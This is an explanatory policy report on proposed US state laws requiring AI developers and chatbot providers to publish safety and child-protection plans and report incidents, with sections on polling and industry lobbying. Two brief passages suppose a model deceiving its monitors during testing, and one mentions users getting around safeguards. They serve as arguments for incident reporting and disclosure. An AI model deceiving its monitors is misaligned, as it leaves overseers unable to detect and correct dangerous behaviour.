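Utah's bill would require a large frontier developer to report a child safety incident to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days of discovering it. Tennessee's bill sets the same deadline for chatbot providers, who would report to the attorney general. The report could be short, since Legilist's summary of the Tennessee bill lists only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain statement of what happened. The Utah, Illinois and Nebraska bills would also let the public submit reports, so a parent could tell the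 state about a conversation that the company had missed or ignored.

Companies could miss many incidents. The 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the company discovers an incident, and the bills set no minimum effort for finding one. The plan must describe how the company identifies incidents, but a company could choose a method that rarely finds any. The separate 24-hour rule for emergencies covers only critical safety incidents, so a company that learned of a child in immediate danger from its chatbot would still have 15 days to tell the state.

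Under the Illinois bill, only death or bodily injury would count as a child safety incident. A company would have to plan for the risk of its chatbot driving a child to a breakdown, but wouldn't have to report a breakdown that involved no physical injury. The other three bills also count severe emotional distress. However, they all describe behaviour that would count as *causing* harm if a human did it, which suggests that somebody must have been harmed. If the girl in the example had shown the messages to her mother and stayed safe, the company might have had nothing to report, even though the chatbot had failed in the same way.

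### Which chatbots and companies the bills cover

A covered chatbot is a service that lets ordinary people have conversations in which a foundation model generates humanlike responses. It must have at least one million monthly active users, and minors must be foreseeably likely to use it. Banning under-18s in the terms of service doesn't exempt a company if it is foreseeable that they will use the chatbot anyway. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT qualify. StateScoop reports that Tennessee's amended bill excluded some other chatbots, including those in video games and customer service.

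Utah's bill covers the fewest companies because it applies only to large frontier developers that run a covered chatbot themselves. The other three bills create a separate category, the large chatbot provider, which can include companies that have never trained a model. A company falls into this category if it offers a covered chatbot in the state and, with its affiliates, has at least $25 million in yearly revenue.

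Tennessee's bill would have fined large chatbot providers up to $50,000 per violation. That is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company in the category, the same share as a $1 million fine for the smallest large frontier developer. The biggest AI companies would be both large chatbot providers and large frontier developers, and it is unclear which maximum fine would apply if one of them broke a child-safety rule. In Utah, the much higher fines for large frontier developers would also have applied to child-safety violations.

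NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, told a Tennessee Senate committee that the definition would cover a company with 40 employees that provides an AI tutor to schools. The definition would cover that company only if it or its affiliates earned $25 million a year and the tutor had a million monthly users, which would be unusual for a company that size. NetChoice also described a Nashville startup with a dozen employees and $3 million in seed funding that builds tools for planning hospital discharges. That startup would almost certainly be exempt, because seed funding isn't revenue and few children would use its tools.

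### Would the bills cover an app that runs on another company's model?

A companion app offers users a simulated friend or partner, and its maker can rent the underlying model from a larger developer. Utah's bill wouldn't cover a company with $30 million in revenue whose companion app has two million monthly users, because the company isn't a frontier developer. The developer that supplied the model wouldn't have to plan for the app's risks either, because it doesn't operate the app.

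In Tennessee, the company would count as a large chatbot provider and have to publish a plan. But Legilist's summary defines a child safety risk as one from "a frontier developer's" model in a chatbot that the same developer operates. Read literally, that definition excludes the companion app, so its maker would have no child safety risks to assess. The same would be true of a company that had trained its own model with less than 10^26 operations.

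The company would still have to report incidents in Tennessee, where the definition of an incident refers only to a covered chatbot. In Illinois it would avoid that requirement too, because HB 4705 defines an incident as harm that results from a child safety risk.

This looks like a drafting mistake, because a separate category with a $25 million threshold would have little point if the duties applied only to frontier developers' own chatbots. A court might therefore read the definition broadly, but a company facing a fine would insist on the literal wording. The Nebraska Legislature's *Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act* (2026), the original text of LB 1083, avoids the problem by defining the risk as one that "a covered chatbot" will harm a minor, whoever made the model. LegiScan records three amendments that Tennessee's House adopted on 16 April, after Legilist's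 summary, which may have fixed the wording there.

| | Utah HB 286 | Tennessee HB 1898 (March summary) | Nebraska LB 1083 (original) | Illinois HB 4705 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a plan for children | Large frontier developers that run a covered chatbot | Large chatbot providers | Large chatbot providers | Large chatbot providers |
| What the risk definition covers | A frontier developer's model in its own chatbot | A frontier developer's model in its own chatbot | Any covered chatbot | A frontier developer's model in its own chatbot |
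| Harms that count as an incident | Death, injury or severe distress | Death, injury or severe distress | Death, injury or severe distress | Death or injury |
| When summaries are due | Before the model goes into the chatbot | Before | Before or at the same time | Before or at the same time |

### Is child safety a matter for the model or the product?

CCIA objected that the Tennessee bill regulates AI at the wrong stage. In a letter of 10 April, it argued that companies protect children mainly in the finished product, through parental controls and versions suited to a child's age. It said the bill would instead impose "design-based requirements at the model development stage". CCIA argued that forcing changes to general-purpose models might make them less flexible and leave companies with fewer options for building safer products for children.

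Most of this doesn't match the bill. The bill places the child-safety duties on the company that offers the chatbot, and it defines the risk in terms of how a model behaves "when used as part of a covered chatbot". It doesn't prescribe any safeguard, so a provider could leave its model unchanged, rely entirely on parental controls and a filter on the chatbot's replies, and describe those in its plan. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project told Tennessee's AI advisory council that the bill didn't set rules for how companies must build models.

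CCIA's objection to the bill's timing and emphasis is stronger. The bill would require a provider to publish its assessments before putting a model into a chatbot, and would require new ones only when the model changes. If product features provide most of the protection, a company should also report on changes to those features. That is a reason to require new assessments after more kinds of changes, but CCIA asked legislators to reject the bill.

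The model also matters more than the letter suggests. TACIR notes that developers don't always know how a chatbot will respond to a given prompt, and that safeguards have failed both on their own and when users deliberately got around them. A parental control that limits a child to an hour a day doesn't change what the model writes.

### Laws that restrict chatbots directly

Most states that legislated on chatbots instead told operators what their products must or must not do. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists 16 enacted state laws, 14 of which require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. California's SB 243, a 2025 law, is typical. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, to remind minors to take breaks, and to stop their chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for minors, according to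 *SB 1119* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a follow-up bill.

Rules like these are easier to enforce than a plan, because anyone with an account can check whether a reminder appears. They also set a minimum that a company can't weaken by rewriting its plan. But they address only the harms that legislators thought of, and an operator can show every required reminder while its chatbot gives harmful advice between them. A plan can cover new risks and reveal test results that outsiders wouldn't otherwise see, if the company tests seriously.

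Direct rules can also be too strict to obey. Tennessee's *Curbing Harmful AI Technology (CHAT) Act*, introduced as SB 1700 in January 2026, would have barred operators from offering minors any companion chatbot "capable of" certain harmful behaviours. These included encouraging self-harm or drug use, having sexual conversations, urging a child to keep secrets, and putting validation of the child ahead of safety. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation, and families could have sued for punitive damages. Since no developer can guarantee that a model will never do any of these things, a cautious operator would probably have excluded minors altogether.

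The Senate Commerce and Labor Committee's amendment to SB 1700 deleted the entire text and replaced it with an order for TACIR to study chatbot regulation. The Senate then passed the bill 31–0 and the House passed it 90–0, so those votes don't show support for the original restrictions. PRIA's *SB 1700* (2026), a bill tracker's page, shows that the Senate adopted the amendment on 14 April, immediately before its vote, and that the House voted a week later. A second amendment removed the study's deadline of 31 January 2027.

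The study became law as Public Chapter 1082. TACIR will begin it after finishing the separate study of AI and child safety, which is due for approval in January 2027. The child-safety study also began as a much harsher bill, which would have made it a felony to knowingly train an AI in ways that might cause harms such as encouraging suicide. The only chatbot rule Tennessee enacted in 2026 bans presenting chatbots to the public as qualified mental health professionals.

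Nebraska's committee went further than most states when it replaced the text of LB 1083. The Nebraska Legislature's *Amendments to LB1083* (2026) would have required platforms, from 2028, to verify ages and keep minors away from chatbots with "human-like features". Those features included claiming or implying emotions, inviting emotional attachment, and prompting users to return for companionship. The amended bill would have addressed lonely children who talk to chatbots late into the night, whom the original bill probably missed.

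In Utah, Fiefia sponsored both kinds of bill. His HB 438, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have required companion chatbot operators to prevent replies that encourage suicide or self-harm and to refer users in crisis to a hotline. For minors, operators would also have had to show a reminder every three hours, give parents controls over time limits and stored data, and take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from encouraging drug use, sexual conduct or eating disorders. Fines would have been low, at up to $2,500 per violation, rising to $50,000 for breaking an administrative or court order.

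Fiefia proposed the third rewrite of HB 438 on 5 March, a day before the session ended. The bill had passed at least one chamber but did not become law, and Gluck and Fryc list it as inactive.

HB 438 would have closed the gap that HB 286 left for companion apps. It made the company that controls the chatbot's design responsible, exempted companies that only supplied the model, and set no minimum revenue or number of users. But the final version covered only chatbots that present themselves as primarily useful for companionship or an emotional relationship. It probably wouldn't have covered ChatGPT, the product in the Adam Raine case, which Fiefia had cited when introducing HB 286.

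## The case for the bills, and the complaint that they are too weak

Supporters of HB 286 accepted that most AI companies had already voluntarily committed to writing safety plans. Cabrera reports that Fiefia told the Utah committee the state was only asking companies to post those plans publicly. Supporters still thought the bill would change a good deal, because a company under competitive pressure can drop a voluntary promise, and the public often can't tell when it has.

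### Why a voluntary promise might not last

A company that delays a model to finish testing bears the expense and may lose customers to a rival that tested less. Every company might prefer that all test thoroughly, but none can rely on the others to do so. Fiefia told Deseret News (2026) that competition had made safety precautions an afterthought. His main example was the disputed case of Adam Raine. Adam Billen of Encode AI, a nonprofit that campaigned for the bill, said the public had already learned from social media not to trust technology companies to protect families voluntarily.

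An opinion article in Deseret News in February 2026 said that OpenAI had quietly removed a commitment to "safety" from its mission statement. The change illustrates how easily a company can withdraw a public commitment. It is weak evidence that testing got worse, because a mission statement is a poor guide to how a company tests its models.

Under HB 286, a company would have had to publicly justify any major change to its plan and could have faced a fine for ignoring it, which would have made its promises harder to withdraw and riskier to break. *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a Model Republic newsletter article defending the bill, reports that Google and OpenAI are already failing to follow their own rules under California's SB 53, an accusation outsiders can make only when they can read the rules.

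But the bill would have helped in a case like Raine's only if the company's plan had included the steps that Fiefia says it skipped. A company with a less specific plan could have released the same model on the same day without breaking the law.

### What developers know that the state doesn't

The academics who advised Governor Newsom after he vetoed SB 1047 made the most careful argument for disclosure. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) endorse no particular bill but favour laws that generate evidence. They reason that rules based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless, but that harm may come before strong evidence does. Companies already hold much of the evidence, because they run the tests and see the failures. A 2024 index of what major developers disclose gave them average scores of 47% on risks, 31% on what they do about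 those risks, and 15% on how their models affect society after release.

The report's main historical warning is tobacco. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, and cigarette companies' own research confirmed it, but the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Lawsuits eventually exposed the evidence. The 1998 settlement cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years, but it came long after better information could have changed people's habits. Similarly, ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly treated such forecasts as speculative.

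Bommasani and colleagues don't attribute the same motives to AI companies, and the comparison is also imperfect because AI developers have often publicised their own alarming results, whereas tobacco companies hid a harm that was already killing their customers. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. A legal duty matters less for a company that publishes such findings anyway, but it would cover less forthcoming rivals and still apply if the company changed its mind.

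The report also argues that disclosure can improve the competition that worried Fiefia. If customers and journalists can compare companies' safety practices, and outsiders can verify the claims, careful companies gain an advantage over careless ones, which attract scrutiny. The authors expect the burden to be small because companies already produce much of the information for their own use. Companies could give commercially sensitive details only to the government.

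Incident reports are meant to catch problems that testing misses. Regulators already collect reports of aviation incidents and of illness after vaccination to look for patterns. Suppose three developers each find a model deceiving its monitors in the same way. Each might treat the behavior as a quirk of its own model, but an office that received all three reports could warn the rest of the industry before anyone got hurt. Bommasani and colleagues describe such a system as a starting point for regulation that need not impose any other requirement.

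### A light rule for powerful companies

Fiefia told the committee that his bill contained "No content mandates, no government pre-approval, no micromanaging algorithms," and that it didn't touch development. The bill set no technical standard for building a model, but Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate, was concerned that it would influence how companies create future models, according to Deseret News. Supporters should have wanted that influence, because a law that had no effect on how companies prepare a model couldn't prevent a rushed launch. Fiefia's description doesn't fit every combined bill, since Illinois's HB 4705 would have banned the use of models that pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk.

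Justin Haskins of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, made the conservative case in the Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026). He argued that conservatives usually want powerful institutions to be open about the harm their products can do, and that HB 286 would achieve this without a new agency or a private right to sue. He also warned that multinational companies would otherwise follow European or Chinese rules, written by people who don't share American traditions of free speech. That is a weaker argument for this bill, because a company could follow European rules everywhere and describe them in its Utah plan.

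In Tennessee, the bill's sponsors, Senator Ken Yager and Representative Jason Zachary, also stressed foreign threats. A press release for the bill, quoted in Upper Cumberland Business Journal's *Series of lawsuits has alleged that AI chatbots contributed to the deaths*, warned that adversaries in North Korea and China had already used AI to attack American businesses and hospitals, and that AI companies expected their best systems to be able to help make biological weapons soon. Zachary told a House committee that the state should act without waiting for Congress, according to Citizen Portal's *Tennessee committee advances AI‑safety bill requiring disclosures, AG reporting for major models* (2026), an AI-written summary of the hearing.

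Child-safety advocates made a simpler appeal at the Utah hearing, according to KSL's *Actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt visits Utah to urge regulations on 'amoral' AI companies*. Elizabeth Jenkins, an adviser to the Child First Policy Center, called the bill "a tool for transparency and basic accountability". Ally Terry, co-founder of a group called G-Rated School, said parents faced a bewildering range of choices about their children's technology.

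Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, focused on the White House's opposition to the bill. Its president, Brad Carson, dismissed federal promises to protect children online as "lip service" (MacKenzie, *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill*).

### Did 90% of Utah voters support the bill?

The headline of the press release for HB 286, which Utah Policy published, claimed that 90% of Utah voters "support the bill". According to the text below it, 90% of respondents favoured the less specific idea of making AI developers adopt safety and security protocols that deal with both critical risks and harm to children, including 76% who favoured it strongly. Respondents could have agreed with that while imagining protocols written by the state.

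The polling firm Public Opinion Strategies conducted the survey in January 2026 for the Secure AI Project and Encode AI, the two groups that the press release quotes in support of the bill. Deseret News reported that more than 90% of voters backed every component of HB 286. Neither the article nor the text of the press release gives the sample size or the exact questions, so readers can't check whether respondents heard any argument against the bill.

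A Massachusetts poll sponsored by Anthropic suggests that support depends heavily on the question asked. GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations* (2026) reports that 75% of voters supported a bill that would require major developers to create safety frameworks and would set up a commission on AI. But average support for nine specific measures, including 24-hour reporting and whistleblower protection, was only 56%. Republicans were less supportive than other voters, so different questions are a more plausible explanation for Utah's much higher figures than its conservative electorate.

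Two other surveys give a better idea of opinion in Utah, though neither asked about HB 286. *Utah Poll* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of more than 500 Utah voters, in which 63% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats supported states' right to regulate AI. The institute opposes federal efforts to block state AI laws. *Utah & AI* (Monson, 2026) reports a survey of 1,147 Utah voters for the Sutherland Institute, a Utah think tank. Respondents held parents most responsible for children's safety with AI and government least, but in each area except family life, between 73% and 87% supported some regulation.

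Monson concludes that the law should set general guidelines and leave parents, schools and companies room to decide how to protect children. HB 286 arguably did that, since each company would have written its own plan. Together, the polls are good evidence that most Utah voters wanted some regulation of AI, but they don't show that 90% wanted this bill.

Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) reports that Encode AI also used the survey results in mass text messages urging voters to lobby their representatives. Encode gave Fiefia's campaign $10,000 in January, days before he introduced the bill. In Nebraska, Encode and the Secure AI Project spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying between January and mid-March. A spokesman for the Secure AI Project replied that public support for AI safeguards probably explains why so many legislators approach the group.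 These facts do not show that the poll is wrong, but they are a reason to want the full questionnaire.

### Why disclosure might not be enough

At the Utah hearing, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained that more laws govern making and selling a sandwich than govern AI. His comparison supports a much stronger bill than HB 286, which he was there to defend. A sandwich shop must meet hygiene standards it didn't write, and an inspector can close it. HB 286 would have let each AI company write its own standards and given no official the power to stop a launch.

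Self-written plans are a problem because the law then checks whether a company follows its plan, not whether it is safe. One developer might promise to hold back any model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, while another promises only to "consider" its test results. The state could fine the first for a single breach, but the second could release a model despite an alarming test result and still comply fully. TechBuzz News (2026) raised a related doubt about HB 286, that some failures may become visible only after they have done harm. Incident reports may therefore come too late to prevent a first disaster, though they can help prevent another.

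People who want more than disclosure suggest several remedies, including liability, which SB 1047 would have expanded. A company that expects to pay for the damage its model causes has a reason to reduce even risks its plan omits. The February opinion article in Deseret News cites the Institute for Family Studies' finding that more than 70% of Utah voters wanted AI companies to face serious liability for major harm. However, a lawsuit comes after the harm, and damages from a catastrophe could exceed what a company can pay.

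Approval before release would avoid that delay. If popularity is a reason to pass HB 286, it also supports stronger requirements such as this one. In September 2025, the advocacy group Demand Progress commissioned a poll asking whether companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. The group's *Instead of Listening to Americans* reports that 79% of voters agreed, and its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) gives a sample of 1,700 registered voters. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from AIPI, a policy group that polls on AI, found that voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%.

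A few proposals would limit development itself. According to Model Republic, Tennessee's SB 1493 would make it a felony to train a model to give users emotional support.

These critics can draw on the California Report, which calls transparency necessary but insufficient. Its examples of successful regulation are pesticide controls, building codes and seat belts, none of which relies mainly on disclosure. California's building code limits the height of each step to 7.5 inches rather than requiring builders to publish a stair-safety plan, and the federal government has required seat belts in all new cars since 1968.

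The best reply is that those rules rest on better knowledge. Engineers can measure what a seat belt does in a crash, while the report describes current methods of testing AI models as "nascent and ad hoc". A legislature that wrote a binding safety test now might choose a bad one and find it hard to replace. This is a strong objection to fixing technical standards in a statute, but a weaker one to letting an expert official intervene when a company's own tests show that a model is dangerous.

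### Disclosure as a first step

Supporters also answer that disclosure is what legislatures will pass and governors will sign. SB 53 became law in California only after Wiener had given up the strictest parts of SB 1047, and New York softened its act too. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, describes the California outcome as a loss, in which lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law. Fiefia made similar concessions in Utah, removing safety protocol standards and the outside audit.

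Those concessions didn't save his bill. According to Model Republic, White House officials told him that no change would satisfy them. Tennessee's bill also lapsed, even after amendments had narrowed it. The White House opposed a Utah bill that required only disclosure, but the Illinois legislature insisted on more and enacted a yearly independent audit, so the argument that only weaker bills can pass depends heavily on the state.

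Supporters argue more convincingly that stronger rules need the information that disclosure produces. A legislature can't write sensible standards without knowing which tests companies run and how models fail. The California Report takes seriously the charge of "transparency washing", in which companies and governments pursue openness in place of real change. It answers that journalists, researchers and officials can act on what companies publish, especially if the government plans in advance how it will use the information. HB 286 had only a modest version of such a plan, because the legislative committee that received the yearly anonymised summary would have had no duty to respond.

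Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a leading advocate for these bills, also wants more than disclosure. In July 2026 he told GBH that an official should eventually be able to block unsafe behaviour, after reviewing advice from technical experts independent of AI companies and political pressure. He acknowledged that no state bill then under consideration would grant this power. His disagreement with the critics is therefore mostly about whether a disclosure law makes such a power more likely.

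Requiring developers to publish their plans could hasten stricter regulation by revealing problems that justify it, or delay it by persuading legislators that they have already dealt with the issue. The tobacco companies seem to have understood the second possibility. In the 1960s they lobbied for a one-line warning on cigarette packs and fought stronger measures, including a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones.

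## Which companies and trade groups oppose the bills, and what they want instead

The public opponents of the combined bills were mostly trade associations and free-market campaign groups rather than AI developers themselves. Google, Meta and Amazon all have ties to at least one of these associations, but the debate over Illinois's SB 315 showed that the associations don't speak for every developer of large models.

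### Who spoke against the bills

NetChoice made the fullest case against the bills in written testimony to Tennessee's Senate Judiciary Committee on 23 March 2026. A joint court brief, CCIA's *FTC v. Amazon Brief Amici Curiae* (2023), lists Meta, Etsy and Google's YouTube among NetChoice's members. NetChoice has since said that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is also a member.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed Nebraska's LB 1083 and Tennessee's HB 1898 in writing. It represents communications and technology firms that, by its own count, employ more than 1.6 million people. Wikipedia lists Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta as members.

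Cabrera reports that TechNet's witness at the Utah hearing in January, Andrew Wood, called HB 286 "overly prescriptive and untested" and said it went well beyond the laws in California and New York. He had a point, since neither state requires a child protection plan or a report of every theft of model weights. Most members of the public who commented supported the bill. The executives TechNet (2026) lists on its website include Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, and David Zapolsky, Amazon's chief legal officer.

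The Council for Citizens Against Government Waste (CCAGW) is the lobbying arm of Citizens Against Government Waste, which campaigns against wasteful public spending, rather than an association of technology companies. Its president wrote to Tennessee's House on 13 April on behalf of 5,441 members and supporters in the state, predicting that vague paperwork requirements would lead many AI companies to abandon Tennessee (Schatz, 2026). He also warned of penalties for failing to publish an "approved" safety plan, although NetChoice's testimony describes the child safety plan as one the company would draft itself. The House passed the bill 94–0 three days after the letter.

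The bills met less opposition in Nebraska and Illinois. Nobody testified against Nebraska's bill, and the argument in Illinois was mainly about SB 315 and its yearly audit. TechNet's Ninia Linero told a committee in May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications, according to Dougherty.

### How the objections fit together

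Together, the objections amount to an argument that states should wait for Congress. Opponents say that only the federal government should regulate how companies develop AI models, because the models cross state lines ("Can states make these rules, or is this for the federal government?"). They also say that a safety plan expresses a company's judgment, so requiring the company to publish it compels speech ("Do the disclosure duties violate the First Amendment?"), and that an injured child's family could use a published plan against the company in court ("Would published safety plans make companies easier to sue?"). If every state wrote its own version, they argue, companies would have to pay to comply with all of them, which small companies could least afford ("What compliance costs, and who pays").

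### One federal standard, but when?

CCIA, NetChoice and CCAGW all prefer federal rules to state ones. In a 2025 press release addressed to the Senate, NetChoice backed a temporary pause on state AI regulation, which it said would give Congress room to write national rules. In the *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), the free-market campaign group Americans for Prosperity and its allies asked Congress to override "certain" state AI laws for a limited period while it developed a lasting framework.

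A pause would give Congress time to pass a law but wouldn't require it to do so. If the pause covered frontier-safety laws, the largest developers might have no legal duty to publish a safety plan anywhere in the United States until Congress acted.

As a compromise, Tennessee's bill would have become void once Congress enacted a federal AI framework. CCIA replied that federal legislation might take years, during which companies would face compliance costs and legal uncertainty. That fairly describes the burden on companies, but legislators gave the same delay as their main reason for acting at state level.

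### Existing law, and duties for the firm that sells the product

NetChoice set out its alternative most fully on 31 July 2026, in comments on a draft policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency. The draft covers when AI companies deceive consumers about the accuracy of their systems. NetChoice (2026) welcomed the FTC's reminder that Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices, already applies to AI, and hoped it would deter states from adding "superfluous rules".

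Section 5 of the FTC Act could cover part of what the combined bills do. If a developer told customers it had run a safety test that it never ran, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. But a ban on deception has little effect on a company that promises nothing, and it doesn't require a company to write a safety plan, publish its test results or tell an official that its model's weights have been stolen.

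NetChoice also wants the law to distinguish developers, which train models, from deployers, which build products on them. Its example is a startup that makes a customer service assistant by choosing and tuning a model, writing the instructions for every exchange, deciding what the assistant will refuse, and designing the interface. The laboratory that trained the model may never learn that the assistant exists. NetChoice concludes that any duty to disclose to the public should fall on the startup, because it offers the product to the public, and that the laboratory should only have to keep publishing technical documentation for the businesses that license its model.

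This is a sensible way to divide responsibility for a chatbot used by children, and Tennessee's bill largely followed it by giving the child-safety duties to the company that offers the chatbot. NetChoice had opposed those duties four months earlier. The two positions don't strictly conflict, because the FTC comments are about deception, not safety plans, but they suggest that moving duties to the deployer wouldn't be enough to win NetChoice's support.

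The distinction works much less well for catastrophic risk. The startup can't know whether the laboratory protects its weights, or whether the model tried to deceive its monitors during testing. If only deployers had to disclose, nobody with that knowledge would have to share it.

NetChoice objected to parts of the administration's approach. It told the FTC that a policy statement can't override state law, and that policing a model's "ideological objectives" would violate the First Amendment. It wanted the commission to report to Congress on conflicting state rules, propose a "substantive federal standard" and recommend a clause that expressly displaces state law. NetChoice didn't specify what safety duties, if any, that standard should impose on frontier developers, so it isn't yet possible to compare how well the standard and the combined bills would protect the public.

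### The chatbot laws that Google supports

The industry accepted some state rules for chatbots. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho that closely resembled a new Oregon law. The bills typically required a chatbot to state regularly that it isn't human and to avoid prompting suicidal thoughts, with extra protections for minors. Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Arizona and Nebraska. Nebraska's was Senator Bostar's LB 1185, which CCIA had recommended over the combined bill.

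These bills were easier on companies than Oregon's law. All except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have spared Google and Meta from rules for some of their most popular chatbots. The bills limited the terms on which victims could sue, and the strictest of them left enforcement to the attorney general alone. They also narrowed when the rules for children applied. Hawaii's bill, for example, applied them only if a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor.

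There is good evidence that Google lobbied for particular provisions in the bills, but not that it drafted them. Transformer argues that the bills' shared wording suggests some coordination, and a Google representative proposed changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. Google didn't answer Transformer's questions about its role. A vice president of Chamber of Progress, a trade group that counts Google as a member, said he hadn't seen any model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see".

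Chamber of Progress disliked Hawaii's rule on minors because it feared the rule would push companies to verify ages or collect too much data on how people behave. Child-safety advocates had the opposite concern, that companies could escape the rule by not learning their users' ages. Google supported the bill despite these objections.

The White House seems to have drawn a similar line between kinds of bill. It called Utah's HB 286 "unfixable" in the February letter that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published. According to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*, the administration focused on blocking California-style frontier rules but let states proceed with child protections for companion chatbots. It was therefore an ally of companies that could accept chatbot rules but not frontier rules.

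### Where companies part from their associations

Anthropic is the clearest exception to the industry's opposition. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, its head of state government relations said that Anthropic was the first AI laboratory to support SB 315. He praised the independent verification that TechNet had objected to. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes fierce lobbying against SB 315 by the technology industry, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not join. It also reports that an audit requirement was dropped from New York's RAISE Act after months of negotiations under heavy industry influence.

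OpenAI's position has been less steady. In August 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) named OpenAI, Meta and Google as companies preparing to stop states from regulating AI. By April 2026, OpenAI was open to matching rules in Illinois, California and New York. It still preferred federal rules, so its main goal may not have changed. It may have accepted the idea of three similar state laws because it preferred them to fifty different ones.

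| Company | Its own recorded position | Ties to associations | What those associations did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supported SB 315; prefers federal rules | Chamber of Progress | Campaigned against state AI regulation in 2025 |
| Google | Supported three state chatbot bills; worked to block state AI rules in 2025 | CCIA, TechNet, Chamber of Progress, and NetChoice through YouTube | CCIA, TechNet and NetChoice each opposed at least one combined bill |
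| Meta | Worked to block state AI rules in 2025 | CCIA and NetChoice | Both opposed Tennessee's bill |
| xAI | Sued Colorado over its law on algorithmic discrimination | NetChoice | Opposed Tennessee's bill |

Google and Meta also appear on the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations*, apparently for the 2025 pause on state AI laws. The list includes the American Innovators Network and Americans for Prosperity, but not Anthropic or Microsoft. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against large technology companies, counts Microsoft among the companies seeking to override all state AI laws. That is an opponent's description of Microsoft's general aim and doesn't establish its position on any of the four combined bills.

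None of the letters or testimony against the combined bills described above came from Google, Meta or Microsoft under its own name. A company that publicly fights a bill called the Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act risks bad press, while opposing it through a trade association such as CCIA attracts much less attention. But members may not agree with every letter their association sends. NetChoice ended its comments to the FTC by warning that they don't necessarily represent the views of all its members.

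### Lobbying money

Tech Oversight's *653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists* cites an analysis by Issue One, a political reform group, which found that 11 large technology and AI companies spent $20 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. Six of them employed 307 lobbyists between them. The $20 million does not include lobbying in the state legislatures that considered these bills.

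Supporters of the bills also spent money. Encode AI, for example, contributed to Fiefia's campaign and spent money on lobbying in Nebraska with the Secure AI Project. The federal figure is hundreds of times larger than either sum, but it doesn't show how much the two sides spent on the same bills.

### Using a children's package to override state laws

In early March 2026, Roll Call reported that Amy Bos, NetChoice's vice president of government affairs, had acknowledged talk of possibly using "a kid's package" to help Congress pass preemption, meaning federal law that would displace the states' AI laws. Her remark gave critics their best evidence that the industry was using child safety for another purpose. A coalition of parents' and advocacy groups quoted the report the next day in a letter that Tech Oversight (2026) published.

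The coalition treated this as an admission of strategy, but the quoted words describe only a discussion and do not show who took part or whether NetChoice favoured the idea. The coalition also had a stake in the matter, because one of its members, Encode AI, had campaigned for Utah's bill.

The KIDS Act is a set of federal bills on children's online safety. According to the Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills*, a blog post critical of the act, House Republicans advanced it from committee in March over the objections of Democrats, who opposed its limits on state child-safety laws. The full House later passed a version with changed preemption language. According to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026), the Democrat Frank Pallone said this version explicitly let states pass stronger laws, while Senator Maria Cantwell still thought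 it would block lawsuits against social media companies.

NetChoice opposed the version the House passed. It complained that the act failed to "meaningfully preempt" state rules, which is consistent with wanting a children's package that preempts them. But it also argued that the act violated the First Amendment by treating legal speech as harmful to children, and stronger preemption wouldn't have resolved that objection.

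The tactic Bos described resembles the one used by the combined bills' supporters, who had attached frontier rules to child protection, an easier political cause. A federal package could have attached preemption to child protection in the same way. In both cases, legislators who cared mainly about children would have had to accept or reject a much larger AI policy.

### Interest and principle

CCIA's record is the strongest evidence that interest drives some of the opposition. Its April 2026 letter to Tennessee legislators held up California and New York as better models, praising them for making their rules "more targeted and operationally feasible". But CCIA had joined a coalition letter against California's SB 53 and asked New York's governor to veto the RAISE Act. Six months before the Tennessee letter, CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI*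 (2025) said that SB 53, which had become law, presented "major concerns". New York later amended its act, which could explain CCIA's softer view of that state, but SB 53 was already in its final form when CCIA criticized it.

CCIA and NetChoice, which share members, also raise objections about company size that are hard to satisfy together. CCIA objected that the California and New York measures focused on large developers even though smaller ones can build risky models. NetChoice told Tennessee that regulation falls hardest on small businesses. Each objection is reasonable alone, but a state that extended its law to small developers to answer CCIA would worsen the problem NetChoice described.

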